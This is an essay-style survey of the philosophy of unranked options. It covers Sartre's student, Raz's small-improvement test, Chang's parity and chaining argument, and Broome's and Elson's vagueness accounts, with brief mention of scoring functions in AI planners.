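# Goals without a precise ranking: vagueness, incommensurability and parity

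## What does it mean for a goal to leave two options unranked?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its goals and beliefs. The standard version starts from a ranking of every outcome the agent might bring about, from worst to best, with ties allowed. Many philosophers doubt that human values supply such a ranking. They think some pairs of options have no settled order, and that more information would not produce one. Examples include two very different careers, or a duty to a parent and a duty to a country. Two options are *unranked* when neither is determinately better and they are not determinately equal, where "determinately" means that the question has a settled answer. Philosophers disagree about why this happens, and a few deny that it ever does.

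### Rankings and numbers

A precise objective is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Transitivity means that if A matches or beats B, and B matches or beats C, then A must also match or beat C.

Given both properties, a single number can represent each option's place in the ranking. In a finite list, the worst option gets 0, the next one up gets 1, and so on, with tied options sharing a number. A's number is then at least as large as B's exactly when A is at least as good as B. An infinite list may need a further technical condition. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* builds such a measure from answers to questions of the form "Would you prefer x to y", without asking anyone how many units of happiness an option yields.

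Scoring every option with a single number ranks every pair, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. So, as Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, no such scores can represent unranked options, even if the numbers only give positions in an order. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) nevertheless develops a formal parallel to the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of choice under risk without assuming that every pair is ranked.

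Engineers write precise objectives as reward functions, whose total a system learns to maximise, or as loss or cost functions, which it minimises. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a self-driving car's planner that scores each candidate path at every time step by a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency, then takes the path with the best score. Such a function presupposes completeness, because for any two paths, either one scores better or they tie.

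### Sartre's student and the small-improvement test

The stock example of a choice that resists such scoring comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the German occupation of France, a pupil asked Sartre for advice. The pupil's elder brother had died in the offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived only for him. He could stay and help her to live, or leave for England and join the Free French Forces. Staying was sure to help her, but his efforts to fight might "vanish like water into sand", since he could get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre thought that neither Christian charity nor Kant's rule against treating people merely as means could settle the matter, and told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

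Sartre wanted to illustrate what he called abandonment, the condition of people who have no God-given values to lean on. Later philosophers took over the case for a narrower question: how do the two options compare? The legal philosopher Joseph Raz supplied a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat as the origin of the contemporary debate. Applied to the student, it goes like this:

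1. Staying is not better than leaving, and leaving is not better than staying.
2. Improve leaving slightly. Say that a friend can get him through Spain without the wait in the camp. Call this option leaving-plus. It is better than leaving.
3. Leaving-plus is still not better than staying.
4. Suppose that staying and leaving were exactly equal. Leaving-plus is better than leaving, so it would have to be better than anything exactly as good as leaving, and therefore better than staying. Step 3 rules that out. Staying and leaving are not equal.

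Step 4 relies on transitivity. If leaving-plus is at least as good as leaving, and leaving is as good as staying, then leaving-plus is at least as good as staying. Leaving-plus and staying can't be equally good, because leaving would then be as good as leaving-plus, and step 2 says that leaving-plus is better. So leaving-plus must be better than staying. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) reaches the same conclusion from the principle that equally good items can replace each other in any comparison.

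Steps 1 and 3 are judgements that get no support from the logic. If someone feels that a safe route through Spain makes leaving better, that shows only that this improvement was too large, or that leaving was already close to being better. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, holds staying fixed and varies leaving over a range. At the top of the range, the journey is easy and the student's contribution is likely to be great, so leaving is better. At the bottom, the journey is very dangerous and probably futile, so staying is better. In between is a stretch where neither is determinately better. An exact tie would take up only a single point on the range, since the least improvement would break it. Raz's test detects that the stretch is wider than a point.

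The idea predates Raz's work. Chang traces related premises to Leonard Savage, who used them in 1954 to distinguish preference from indifference in behaviour, and finds the first version of the full argument in a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. Raz's example was a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better does not make it better than the musical one.

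Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that there is no truth about their relative value, and that reason permits either choice. He also thought that some goods exist only for people who refuse certain comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025) describes his example of a person who is offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. On Raz's view, believing that companionship and money cannot be compared is part of what qualifies a person for that kind of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anybody who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that incomparability then depends on which social conventions a person has joined. The objection has some force against the spouse example, where the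 argument depends on a refusal to compare, but it does not apply to the lawyer and the clarinettist, where the person is willing to compare and still finds no ranking.

### Indifference, ignorance, disagreement and plural criteria

Being unable to decide between two options is different from being indifferent between them, though the two look similar. Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, illustrates the difference with a buyer who can't decide between a Toyota and a Honda. If the buyer were indifferent, making one car a few dollars cheaper would settle the choice, as it would between two identical Hondas, but often it doesn't. An agent with an unranked pair may refuse to swap one option for the other even for much more than the cent that would persuade an indifferent agent.

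Two options can be hard to rank even when the chooser knows the relevant facts. Sartre's student didn't know whether he would reach England, but Wang imagines that he can predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare, and finds the choice just as hard. Chang prefers cases where the chooser has authority over the answer. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, yet the improved pie still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. There is very little you could be ignorant of here, because the question is only how the two taste to you now.

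Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and that in hard cases we just cannot tell which. They can concede the case of desserts but keep their view about careers and duties, where nobody has that sort of authority. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies that people who have studied such options carefully often take themselves to have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than merely lacking evidence that one is. Epistemicists then have to explain why so many careful people make the same mistake, which shifts the burden of proof but doesn't quite settle the dispute. Both sides can agree that they are disputing whether there is a further fact about which option is better once all the ordinary facts are in.

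A goal can also leave two options unranked when nobody disagrees. Chang describes an appointments committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in print. After reading everything and arguing at length, the members agree that neither has. Even so, the two may be unranked rather than tied, because one more decent article by Aye would not necessarily put Aye ahead. Conversely, two voters can each have a complete ranking of the candidates, and so a precise objective, while disagreeing about every candidate's place.

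Leaving two options unranked is most commonly confused with having several criteria. Sartre's student has at least two, but several criteria alone don't leave options unranked, because they can trade off at a fixed rate. Suppose a shopper counts one apple as worth one and a half oranges. Three apples and four oranges are then worth 8.5 oranges, and so are one apple and seven oranges. The shopper is exactly indifferent between these bundles, so adding an eighth orange to the second makes it the better one. Another shopper might prefer neither bundle and still have no preference after the eighth orange is added. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, but only the second shopper leaves the bundles unranked. Wang, who uses these two bundles, stresses that the relation between them depends on the agent's preferences.

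Listing the options that no other option matches or beats on every criterion will not distinguish the two shoppers. Neither bundle contains at least as much of both fruits as the other, so both bundles are on each shopper's list. An option can even stay on the list when it is far worse overall, because it is ahead on something trivial. A goal with only one criterion may also leave options unranked. If pleasure varies in quality as well as amount, as John Stuart Mill thought, two pleasures might be unranked even when pleasure is the only value considered.

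### Three vocabularies and three explanations

The literature has no agreed term for options that a goal leaves unranked. "Incommensurable" comes from the Pythagoreans' discovery that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Chang stays close to that origin and calls items incommensurable when no common unit measures them both, which is a much weaker condition than being unranked. In Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, justice and mercy may share no unit, yet a state policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Raz uses "incommensurable" for a failure of ranking, while Broome uses a different word with another meaning.

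| Author | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | incommensurable, or incomparable | neither option is better, and they are not of equal value |
| Chang | incommensurable | no common unit measures both |
| Chang | incomparable | no positive comparative relation holds between them |
| Broome | incommensurate | neither is definitely better, and they are not definitely equally good |

Chang calls a relation positive if it describes how two things stand to each other. "Better than" is positive in this sense, but "not better than" is not. Chang also insists that every comparison is made with respect to something, such as goodness as a career, so the claim that two things cannot be compared is incomplete until that respect is given. The number four and the colour blue cannot be ranked by tastiness, but only because tastiness does not apply to them, and no real choice depends on ranking them that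 way.

"Unranked" is neutral between the explanations, of which there are three main ones:

- Incomparability: no positive relation holds between the options at all.
- Parity: the options do compare, by a fourth relation that is neither better, worse nor equal.
- Vagueness: it is indeterminate which of the three familiar relations holds, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

Raz's test does not establish whether two options are incomparable, on a par or only vaguely ranked. To conclude that they are incomparable because neither is better and they are not equal, Raz must also assume that better, worse and equal are the only possible relations, which Chang denies. Defenders of vagueness question an earlier step, since a judgement that neither option is better may only mean that neither is *definitely* better.

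### What a precise objective adds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think an agent is not at fault for leaving options unranked, because rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require it to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in replacing completeness with a weaker requirement, that the gaps in the ranking could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement.

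The student passes easily. Leaving-plus ranks above leaving, and staying can go above both, level with leaving-plus, between the two, level with leaving, or below both. That makes five complete and transitive rankings, and his values do not single out any of them. Anyone who assigns a number to staying has picked one. The student still has to act, as would a machine in his position, but acting on one occasion commits him to much less than a ranking does. If he stays, he has not settled how much easier the journey would have to become before he ought to go, whereas a scoring function fixes that threshold.

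Wang illustrates this with donated livers. Sharing organs over a wider area gives sicker patients a better chance wherever they live, but it lengthens transport and raises the risk that the organ deteriorates. One rule in a simulation study ranks every candidate by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule produces a single ordering of patients for each liver. The researchers simulated hundreds of such settings, mapped the trade-offs, and left the choice to the policy community. If epistemicists are right, one exchange rate between fairness and survival is correct, and better inquiry could show that a penalty was badly chosen. If there is no exact exchange rate, inquiry can't find the right penalty, and some patients will get a liver ahead of others because of a number that fairness and survival don't determine.

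## Is being on a par a fourth way for two options to compare?

Chang thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Her main example is Mozart and Michelangelo, who she thinks are *on a par* in creativity rather than incomparable.

The difference between parity and incomparability matters to Chang because she thinks nobody can justify choosing one option over another if the two don't compare. On her view, Sartre's student can perhaps choose between staying and leaving for good reasons if the two are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

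### The chaining argument

Chang argues by elimination. She rejects ignorance and vagueness as explanations of the hardest comparisons, and against incomparability she offers what she calls the chaining argument:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and the two are not equally creative.
2. Talentlessi is a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so these two are comparable.
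3. A series of possible sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Each differs from the next by a small change in one respect of creativity and matches him in every other.
4. If two very different artists are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, with the sculptor above that, and so on up to Michelangelo.
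6. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. Some fourth relation holds between them.

Chang keeps Mozart fixed throughout and relies on the fourth step, which we can call the small-step principle. She could finish much sooner by assuming that comparability is transitive, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. But anyone who believes in incomparable options will reject that assumption, because two incomparable things can both be better than some third thing.

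She finds the principle very hard to deny. If a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law are comparable, there is some difference in value between them, even if that difference is zero. It is hard to see how a slightly lower salary in one of them could make them incomparable, with not even a zero difference between them.

### Can a small step destroy comparability?

The principle has exceptions, and Chang gives one herself. Her example assumes that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. In state A, Ann's well-being is 10 and Bob's is 9. In state B, Ann's is 9 and Bob's is 10, so the two states are incomparable. If Ann's well-being in B rises from 9 to 10, B becomes better than A. This small change makes the states comparable, and undoing it would make them incomparable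 again.

Chang therefore limits the principle to comparisons where a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another, as a high salary can make up for an unpleasant office. She accepts that we have to check each case to see whether this is possible.

It isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo qualify. Suppose that creativity consists of originality, technical invention and range. Mozart beats Talentlessi on all three, so we can rank them without trading one quality off against another. Somewhere along the series a sculptor overtakes Mozart on one of the three, and if the qualities can't be traded off, comparability ends at that step. Chang could answer that a sculptor who is slightly more original than Mozart, but hopeless in every other way, is still clearly less creative. That seems right, and it means that some trade-offs are possible. But it doesn't follow that they are still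 possible further up the series, where a sculptor may be far ahead of Mozart in one respect and far behind in another.

Improving an option can also introduce a new consideration. Chang imagines a lawyer's salary rising in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the very rich. If belonging to that class affects how good the career is, the later careers differ from the earlier ones in more than salary, so the small-step principle doesn't cover the series. Chang replies that she needs only one series without such a change, and that nothing similar seems to happen in the series from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.

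Andersson's more basic objection, in *Parity and Comparability* (2016), is that any difference between two things consists of small differences in single respects, so anyone who accepts the small-step principle has already accepted that the things are comparable. Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), her chapter in the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, that incomparable things also differ in value and that she asserts the principle only for certain cases. The first part of this reply is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that no difference in value holds between incomparable things, unless she now means differences in particular respects rather than overall. The second part leaves the argument dependent on an intuition about Mozart and some imaginary sculptors.

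### Is the argument a disguised sorites?

That intuition may be untrustworthy. A person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never turns a person who isn't rich into one who is. Applying this step 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a person with £1 million is not rich. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *sorites* and attribute its false conclusion to the vagueness of a word such as "rich". Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument may go wrong in the same way, with "comparable with Mozart" as the vague term.

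Chang anticipated the worry that her argument is a sorites. Some arguments of the same form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are all natural numbers. A sorites needs a vague term, and vague terms usually apply in degrees. One man can be balder than another, but it seems that two things either compare or they don't. Chang admits that this may not be decisive and puts more weight on which ways of settling borderline cases are acceptable. Anyone who has to sort a borderline bald man into "bald" or "not bald" may as well flip a coin. A coin flip would not settle whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, so Chang concludes that this is not a borderline case of "more creative than".

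Elson grants that conclusion for the sake of argument, but points out that Michelangelo and the sculptors near his level might form a group that is definitely incomparable with Mozart but has a vague boundary. Michelangelo would then be well inside the group, not a borderline case. The vagueness would be further down the series, among sculptors who are neither clearly worse than Mozart nor clearly incomparable with him. That is enough to make the chaining argument a sorites. It would also explain why the small-step principle is so tempting, just as it is tempting to think that a single pound can't make anyone rich.

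If the boundary is sharp instead, the argument is not a sorites. But the small-step principle is then just the claim that no such boundary exists, so the whole case depends on defending the principle, and the rest of the argument adds nothing.

Chang answers in her 2022 chapter that two things are comparable only because some particular relation, such as better or worse, holds between them. She finds it implausible that "comparable" could be vague if none of those relations is vague. Elson can agree, because on the view he describes, "less creative than Mozart" is vague at the lower edge of the incomparable group, but that does not make Michelangelo a borderline case.

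Elson doesn't claim to have refuted parity, or even to have shown that Chang's argument is definitely a sorites. Everyone knows that a person with £1 million is rich, but it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. However, the people Chang set out to persuade already believe in incomparability and accept that it may have vague boundaries, so they have little reason to grant the small-step principle.

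### A difference that favours neither option

Parity might still be the best description of hard comparisons even if the chaining argument fails to prove that it exists. In *Hard Choices*, Chang holds that there is a difference in value between any two comparable options, though it may be zero and may not favour either one. (She sets aside bare rankings, where the size of a difference has no meaning.) A difference that favours neither option is zero if they are equally good and nonzero if they are on a par.

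| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Size of the difference | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
| one is better | yes | above zero | choose the better one |
| equally good | no | zero | pick either, for instance by flipping a coin |
| on a par | no | above zero | commit to one, or drift into it |
| incomparable | there is no difference | none | none: the agent can only "plump" for one |

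Chang argues that values, unlike weights, have quality as well as quantity, so a difference in value can have some size but favour neither side. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing, while apple pie is sweet and comforting, and the difference in tastiness between them is surely not the same as the difference between the sorbet and itself. Roughly, two options are on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A teacher may give a B both to an original but poorly developed paper and to a solid one that only repeats the course material. A thimbleful of sorbet and a generous slice of pie are also different in kind, but they are not in the same neighbourhood, so the sorbet is worse.

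*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) tries to make the idea more exact by modelling a value such as creativity as a list of numbers, one for each respect in which things can be compared. It counts two things as on a par when each is better than the other in some respect, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par. This definition seems too broad. It would put a bundle with more apples on a par with one with more oranges, even for a shopper who trades the fruits at a fixed rate and finds one bundle far better.

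Parity cannot be a form of equality, because it is not transitive. Pie with whipped cream is on a par with lemon sorbet, and lemon sorbet is on a par with plain pie. If parity were transitive, pie with cream would be on a par with plain pie, but it is better than plain pie. "Not worse than" is not transitive either. Plain pie is not worse than sorbet, and sorbet is not worse than pie with cream, yet plain pie is worse than pie with cream.

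A legal career that pays better than a philosophical one, and is on a par with it in every other respect, is also not necessarily better overall. These points distinguish parity from equality, but not from incomparability, which fails to be transitive for the same reason.

### How close are options on a par?

Andreou (2022), in *Parity without Imprecise Equality*, argues that options on a par need not be close in value, although talk of a neighbourhood suggests that they are. If two options are close, anything considerably better than one should also be better than the other. If a glass of champagne is considerably better than a cup of tea but not better than a cup of coffee, then the tea and the coffee are not close in value.

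Andreou then imagines someone who could spend the summer volunteering at a homeless shelter or finishing a philosophy book, where neither plan is better. Volunteering and also giving a needy child a temporary home is considerably better than volunteering alone, but it may still not be better than finishing the book. The two original plans would then be on a par without being close. Erik Carlson, whom Andreou cites, disagrees. He holds that if A and B are on a par, anything much better than A must be better than B.

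Andreou uses grades to explain what a neighbourhood is. Suppose a committee judges dissertations from many disciplines and sorts them into marginal, good, very good and excellent. Two physics dissertations are good, though one is considerably better than the other, and a good creative-writing dissertation cannot be ranked against either. The committee can't divide the good dissertations into an upper and a lower class, because everything in the upper class would have to be better than everything in the lower one. Whichever class the creative-writing dissertation went into, it would have to be either better than the weaker physics dissertation or worse than the stronger one, and it is neither. On Andreou's account, two options are on a par when they are unranked but share a class in the finest grading system that can be applied to them.

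This account gives the word "neighbourhood" a definite meaning, but neighbourhoods can become very large. If one dissertation is unranked against both a good one and an excellent one, the good and excellent dissertations must belong to the same neighbourhood, along with every dissertation ranked between them. The larger the neighbourhoods, the less we learn from hearing that two options are on a par, and the harder it is to distinguish parity from incomparability.

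### Committing and drifting

In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that a choice between options on a par can be rational in a way that a choice between incomparable options can't. Raz thought that a person could rationally choose a pear over an incomparable banana because they want the pear. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant to the choice, it should have counted in the original comparison, so Raz counts it twice. If it isn't relevant, bringing it in changes the comparison, and the pear is better only in the new one.

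Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create new reasons by an act of will. These *will-based* reasons exist because someone has committed to something, whereas ordinary *given* reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the salary that a career pays. Suppose a graduate is torn between law and philosophy and commits to the financial security of a legal career. That commitment gives the graduate a new reason to become a lawyer, which may be enough to make law the better choice. Another graduate might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy instead.

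Nobody else has to accept such a commitment, and the person who makes it can withdraw it the next day, so it is not a promise. People can create will-based reasons only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can will a reason to commit murder when the given reasons are clearly against it.

People can also *drift*. A graduate who goes to law school because it is the easiest path or will please their parents chooses intentionally, but without committing to any feature of the career. Chang, who remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters", counts drifting as rational because it goes against none of the given reasons.

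Broome objects that a commitment may fail to settle the choice. If Sartre's student commits himself to his mother, staying with her becomes more valuable to him, but he still has to weigh it against fighting for France, and the two may remain unranked. Only a total commitment to a single value would rule this out, and such commitments are rare. The small-improvement test gives a reason to expect this, because a commitment improves one option, and the improvement may be too small to settle the choice.

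Chang accepts that this can happen. She says that when a person's given and will-based reasons, taken together, are on a par, the person can create further will-based reasons or drift. Commitment can therefore produce a ranking but is not guaranteed to.

It is also unclear how much of this depends on parity. Chang holds that no reason guides the commitment itself, so the deadlock ends with an act of will, much as it does when someone picks one of two incomparable options without a reason. Her objection to Raz seems to threaten her own account too, because a commitment also brings in a consideration that the first comparison left out. She could answer that a commitment creates a new reason, whereas the desire for the pear existed from the start. But she would then need a further argument to show that people can't create reasons in this way when their options are incomparable.

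## Are unranked options just cases of vagueness?

Broome thinks vagueness can explain unranked options without a fourth relation or a breakdown of comparison. On his view, if neither staying nor leaving seems better for Sartre's student, that is because it is vague which is better, much as it can be vague whether a country is large. We already need vagueness to make sense of words like "large" and "bald", so this explanation would not require a new concept.

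### Soft and hard incommensurateness

Broome starts with colours because he thinks the issue concerns comparisons in general, not just value. He compares one fixed colour, a reddish orange, with a range that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colours near the purple end are definitely not. Some colours in between are borderline cases. He then asks which colours the orange is redder than. It is definitely redder than those near the purple end and definitely not redder than those near the red end, again with borderline cases in between.

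The two borderline regions can line up in three ways:

- *Matching*: they contain the same colours, so every colour in the middle is borderline in both comparisons.
- *Overlapping*: they share some colours, but others are borderline in only one comparison. For instance, it may be borderline whether a certain purplish red is redder than the orange, although the orange is definitely not redder than it.
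- *Non-overlapping*: there is a gap between them. A colour in the gap is definitely not redder than the orange, the orange is definitely not redder than it, and the two are definitely not equally red.

Broome calls incommensurateness *hard* when one option is definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to the other, and *soft* when it is only vague how they rank. Raz and Chang both believe in the hard kind, which Raz calls incomparability and Chang calls parity. They can still accept that "better" is vague. The possible journeys to England would then include some for which leaving is definitely unranked against staying, bordered by others for which it is vague whether leaving is better than staying or unranked against it.

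### The collapsing principle

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argued that no hard zone can have vague boundaries. He relied on his *collapsing principle*, which he applied to every comparative. For "better", the principle says that "X is better than Y" must be true if it is not false and the reverse claim, "Y is better than X", is false. "Not false" covers both true and borderline claims, so the principle makes a borderline comparison true whenever the reverse comparison is false.

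Broome supports the principle by imagining that you have to name a new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Of the two candidates, Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but it isn't false that Exe is greater than Wye. You wouldn't hesitate to choose Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be greater. This inference is doubtful. Even if it is vague whether Exe is greater than Wye or exactly as great, choosing Exe can't be a mistake, whereas choosing Wye might be, so you have reason enough not to hesitate.

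Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* sets out Broome's argument using an example about jobs. Suppose a job in philosophy is hard-incommensurate with each of a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary, from 100 to 150 (in thousands of dollars, say). Suppose also that this range has a blurred edge, so that it is borderline whether a banking job with a salary of 151 is better than the philosophy job or still incommensurate with it.

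1. The philosophy job is not better than banking at 150.
2. Banking at 151 is better than banking at 150, so the philosophy job is not better than banking at 151 either.
3. It is borderline, and therefore not false, that banking at 151 is better than the philosophy job.
4. By the collapsing principle, banking at 151 is better than the philosophy job. That contradicts step 3, where this was only borderline.

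So if there is a hard zone, it has sharp edges, and some exact salary makes banking better. Broome finds this implausible and rejects the hard zone. Rabinowicz points out that the collapsing principle is equivalent to the claim that if it is vague whether X is better than Y, it is also vague whether Y is better than X. This symmetry also excludes overlapping borderlines, leaving only matching ones.

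### Ireland, France and China

Erik Carlson published the first counterexamples to the collapsing principle in 2004. In one of them, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is the better speaker. If it is vague whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, then it is vague whether Alf is better than Beth. Yet Beth is definitely not better than Alf. Broome replied that the principle itself rules out this kind of vagueness.

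In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson therefore looked for a case where the principle leads to a contradiction. When he plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, but otherwise doesn't care about size. Suppose Ireland, France and China are equally good in every other respect. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

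1. Ireland is not better than France, because Ireland isn't large. It is not false that France is better than Ireland, because it is not false that France is large. By the collapsing principle, France is better than Ireland.
2. Only being large could make France better than Ireland, so France is large.
3. France is not better than China, because China is large. It is not false that China is better than France, because it is not false that France isn't large. By the collapsing principle, China is better than France.
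4. China could be better than France only if France were not large, so France is not large.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other. Someone could keep the principle by denying that any country is borderline large, and that any other vague word has borderline cases, but then there would be no vagueness left to explain incommensurateness.

Broome now accepts that Elson's counterexample is sound and that the collapsing principle is not universally true. He thinks the counterexample has limited force, because Elson's preference is contrived and doesn't produce any hard incommensurateness. The only countries definitely neither better nor worse than France are those of exactly the same size, and these are equally good. Broome still finds the principle attractive for ordinary cases and counts it as some evidence against a hard zone.

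Carlson later noticed that Elson's holiday example does not refute a weaker principle, which has the same conditions but concludes only that X is better than Y *or equally good*. France is at least as good as Ireland, and China at least as good as France, whether or not France is large. The weaker principle still rules out a hard zone with blurred edges. In Elson's job example, banking at 151 would have to be better than philosophy or equal to it. If they were equal, philosophy would be better than banking at 150, which contradicts step 1. So banking at 151 would have to be better, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

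Andersson and Herlitz have defended this weaker principle, but Broome sees no reason to believe it once the original is abandoned. The Canberra example doesn't support it, because if it were vague whether Exe was greater than Wye or on a par with him, Exe would still be the safe choice.

### A hard zone with blurred edges

Rabinowicz goes further and builds a model in which vagueness and hard incommensurateness coexist. He defines one thing as better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things as on a par if we may prefer either. It can then be vague which preferences are permissible.

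Rabinowicz's example comes from population ethics. Some people think that adding a person with a moderately good life makes the world neither better nor worse, but that adding a very happy person makes it better. Let A be the world as it is. World B adds one person whose well-being is clearly in this neutral range. World C adds the same person with higher well-being, at the range's vague upper edge. C is definitely better than B, so every permissible ranking puts C above B. He also supposes that, with C at the top, we may rank A above B or B above A. It is vague whether we may also rank A level with C or above it. If we may, C and A are on a par; otherwise, C is better. A and B are on a par in either case, so they are definitely on a par even though the zone of parity has a vague edge.

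The model proves that the combination is coherent, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe in a hard zone, because it assumes that opposite preferences between A and B are both permissible. Someone who shares Broome's view can reply that it is only vague which preference we ought to have.

### Degrees within the unranked zone

Since conceding Elson's counterexample, Broome has relied more on the idea that incommensurateness comes in degrees. As the student's journey gets easier, leaving gets better and also seems to get closer to being better than staying. Vagueness can explain this. There are many admissible ways of making "better than staying" precise, called *sharpenings*, and each draws the line at a different point. An easier journey counts as better than staying on every sharpening on which a harder journey does, and on some others too. In a hard zone, by contrast, every journey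 is definitely not better than staying, and none is any nearer to being better in this sense. Leaving would stop getting closer to being better than staying at the bottom of the zone and start again at the top.

Broome admits that this is inconclusive, because defenders of a hard zone could find degrees elsewhere, though he thinks they would need further assumptions. They seem to need only a few, since they could ask how much easier the journey would have to become before leaving was better than staying, and say that the journeys needing the least improvement are the closest. Broome also uses degrees to explain where the student goes wrong if two successive choices leave him worse off than he had to be.

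Chang doubts that we can always arrange options in such an orderly range. In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, she points out that small changes can introduce new considerations in these ranges, as they can in her own chaining argument, and that improving a career in one respect may make it worse overall. She needs only one suitable series for her argument, but Broome needs one for every hard case, so this problem limits how far he can generalise. The student's journeys do seem to form an orderly range, though.

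### Shifting the burden of proof

Elson defends the vagueness view without relying on the collapsing principle. He argues that value words are vague anyway, and that their vagueness produces something so much like incommensurability that anyone who believes in a further phenomenon has to explain why we need to posit it.

It is hard to deny that words like "stingy" are vague. Suppose a king, a pauper and a merchant each give £5 a month to charity. Whether that is stingy depends on how rich the giver is, so the king is stingy and the pauper isn't. If the merchant is borderline rich, he must be borderline stingy too.

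When a comparison involves several criteria, it may also be vague how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams describes a choice between donating a box of goods to an arts charity and donating it to a charity for the homeless. The first would do 20 units of good for the arts, and the second would relieve 25 units of suffering. Suppose that the weights for the arts and for relieving suffering sum to 1, that the weight for the arts is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and that no weight in this range is determinately correct.

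| Weight on the arts | Arts charity | Homeless charity | Arts charity with one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The homeless charity comes out better at one end of the range of weights and the arts charity at the other, so it is indeterminate which is better. It remains indeterminate if the arts charity gets an extra point. Vague weights can therefore produce the pattern that Raz's small-improvement test detects, without any hard incommensurateness.

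Elson thinks vague exchange rates also explain which options are unranked. In an unranked pair, each option is usually better in some respects and worse in others, because otherwise the exchange rate wouldn't matter. Many pairs with such trade-offs are still clearly ranked, since one option may be better at every admissible rate. Exact equality is rare because the two options would have to tie at every admissible rate.

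Options could be unranked without any vagueness. If we knew only the order in which athletes finished each event of a sporting contest, and had no rule for weighing one event against another, two athletes who had each beaten the other in one event would be definitely unranked. Elson accepts that this is coherent but doubts that any real evaluation works this way. Sports officials convert finishing positions into points, and most people think the gap between first and second matters more than that between thirty-first and thirty-second. If each criterion only put options in order, any two options that were each better on some criterion would be unranked, but many such pairs are clearly ranked.

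His view has the awkward consequence that he must call Alf and Beth incommensurate because it is vague whether Alf is better or merely equal, even though Alf is definitely at least as good. Chang objects more generally that people who dispute how to weigh the different parts of justice are defending rival theories of what justice is, not just different ways of making a vague word precise.

### Can a stipulation settle the matter?

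This complaint is connected to Chang's main argument against the vagueness view. The argument develops her point that a coin flip can settle borderline baldness but not a hard comparison. If you decide to count investment banking as a better career than interior design, how the two careers compare is still an open question. Chang calls this remaining question the *resolutional remainder*. She denies that it is a feeling or that it appears only in important decisions. A teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful can't settle the matter by fiat, though little depends on it.

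Elson thinks no real dispute can remain once people know all the facts and agree that two things are unranked. Suppose Jack and Jill agree in this way that Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked in creativity. If Jack still has reasons based on creativity for putting Mozart first, he thinks Mozart is more creative, so he doesn't believe the two are unranked.

Elson also thinks that baldness and creativity are too different for a fair test, so he imagines two admissions officers with one place left. One applicant has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. If the officers are told to admit the best candidate, they face a hard case. If they are told to prefer the applicant with higher scores unless that applicant has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, they face an ordinary borderline case. Either way, the instructions don't determine whom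 to admit, and the officers have to choose arbitrarily.

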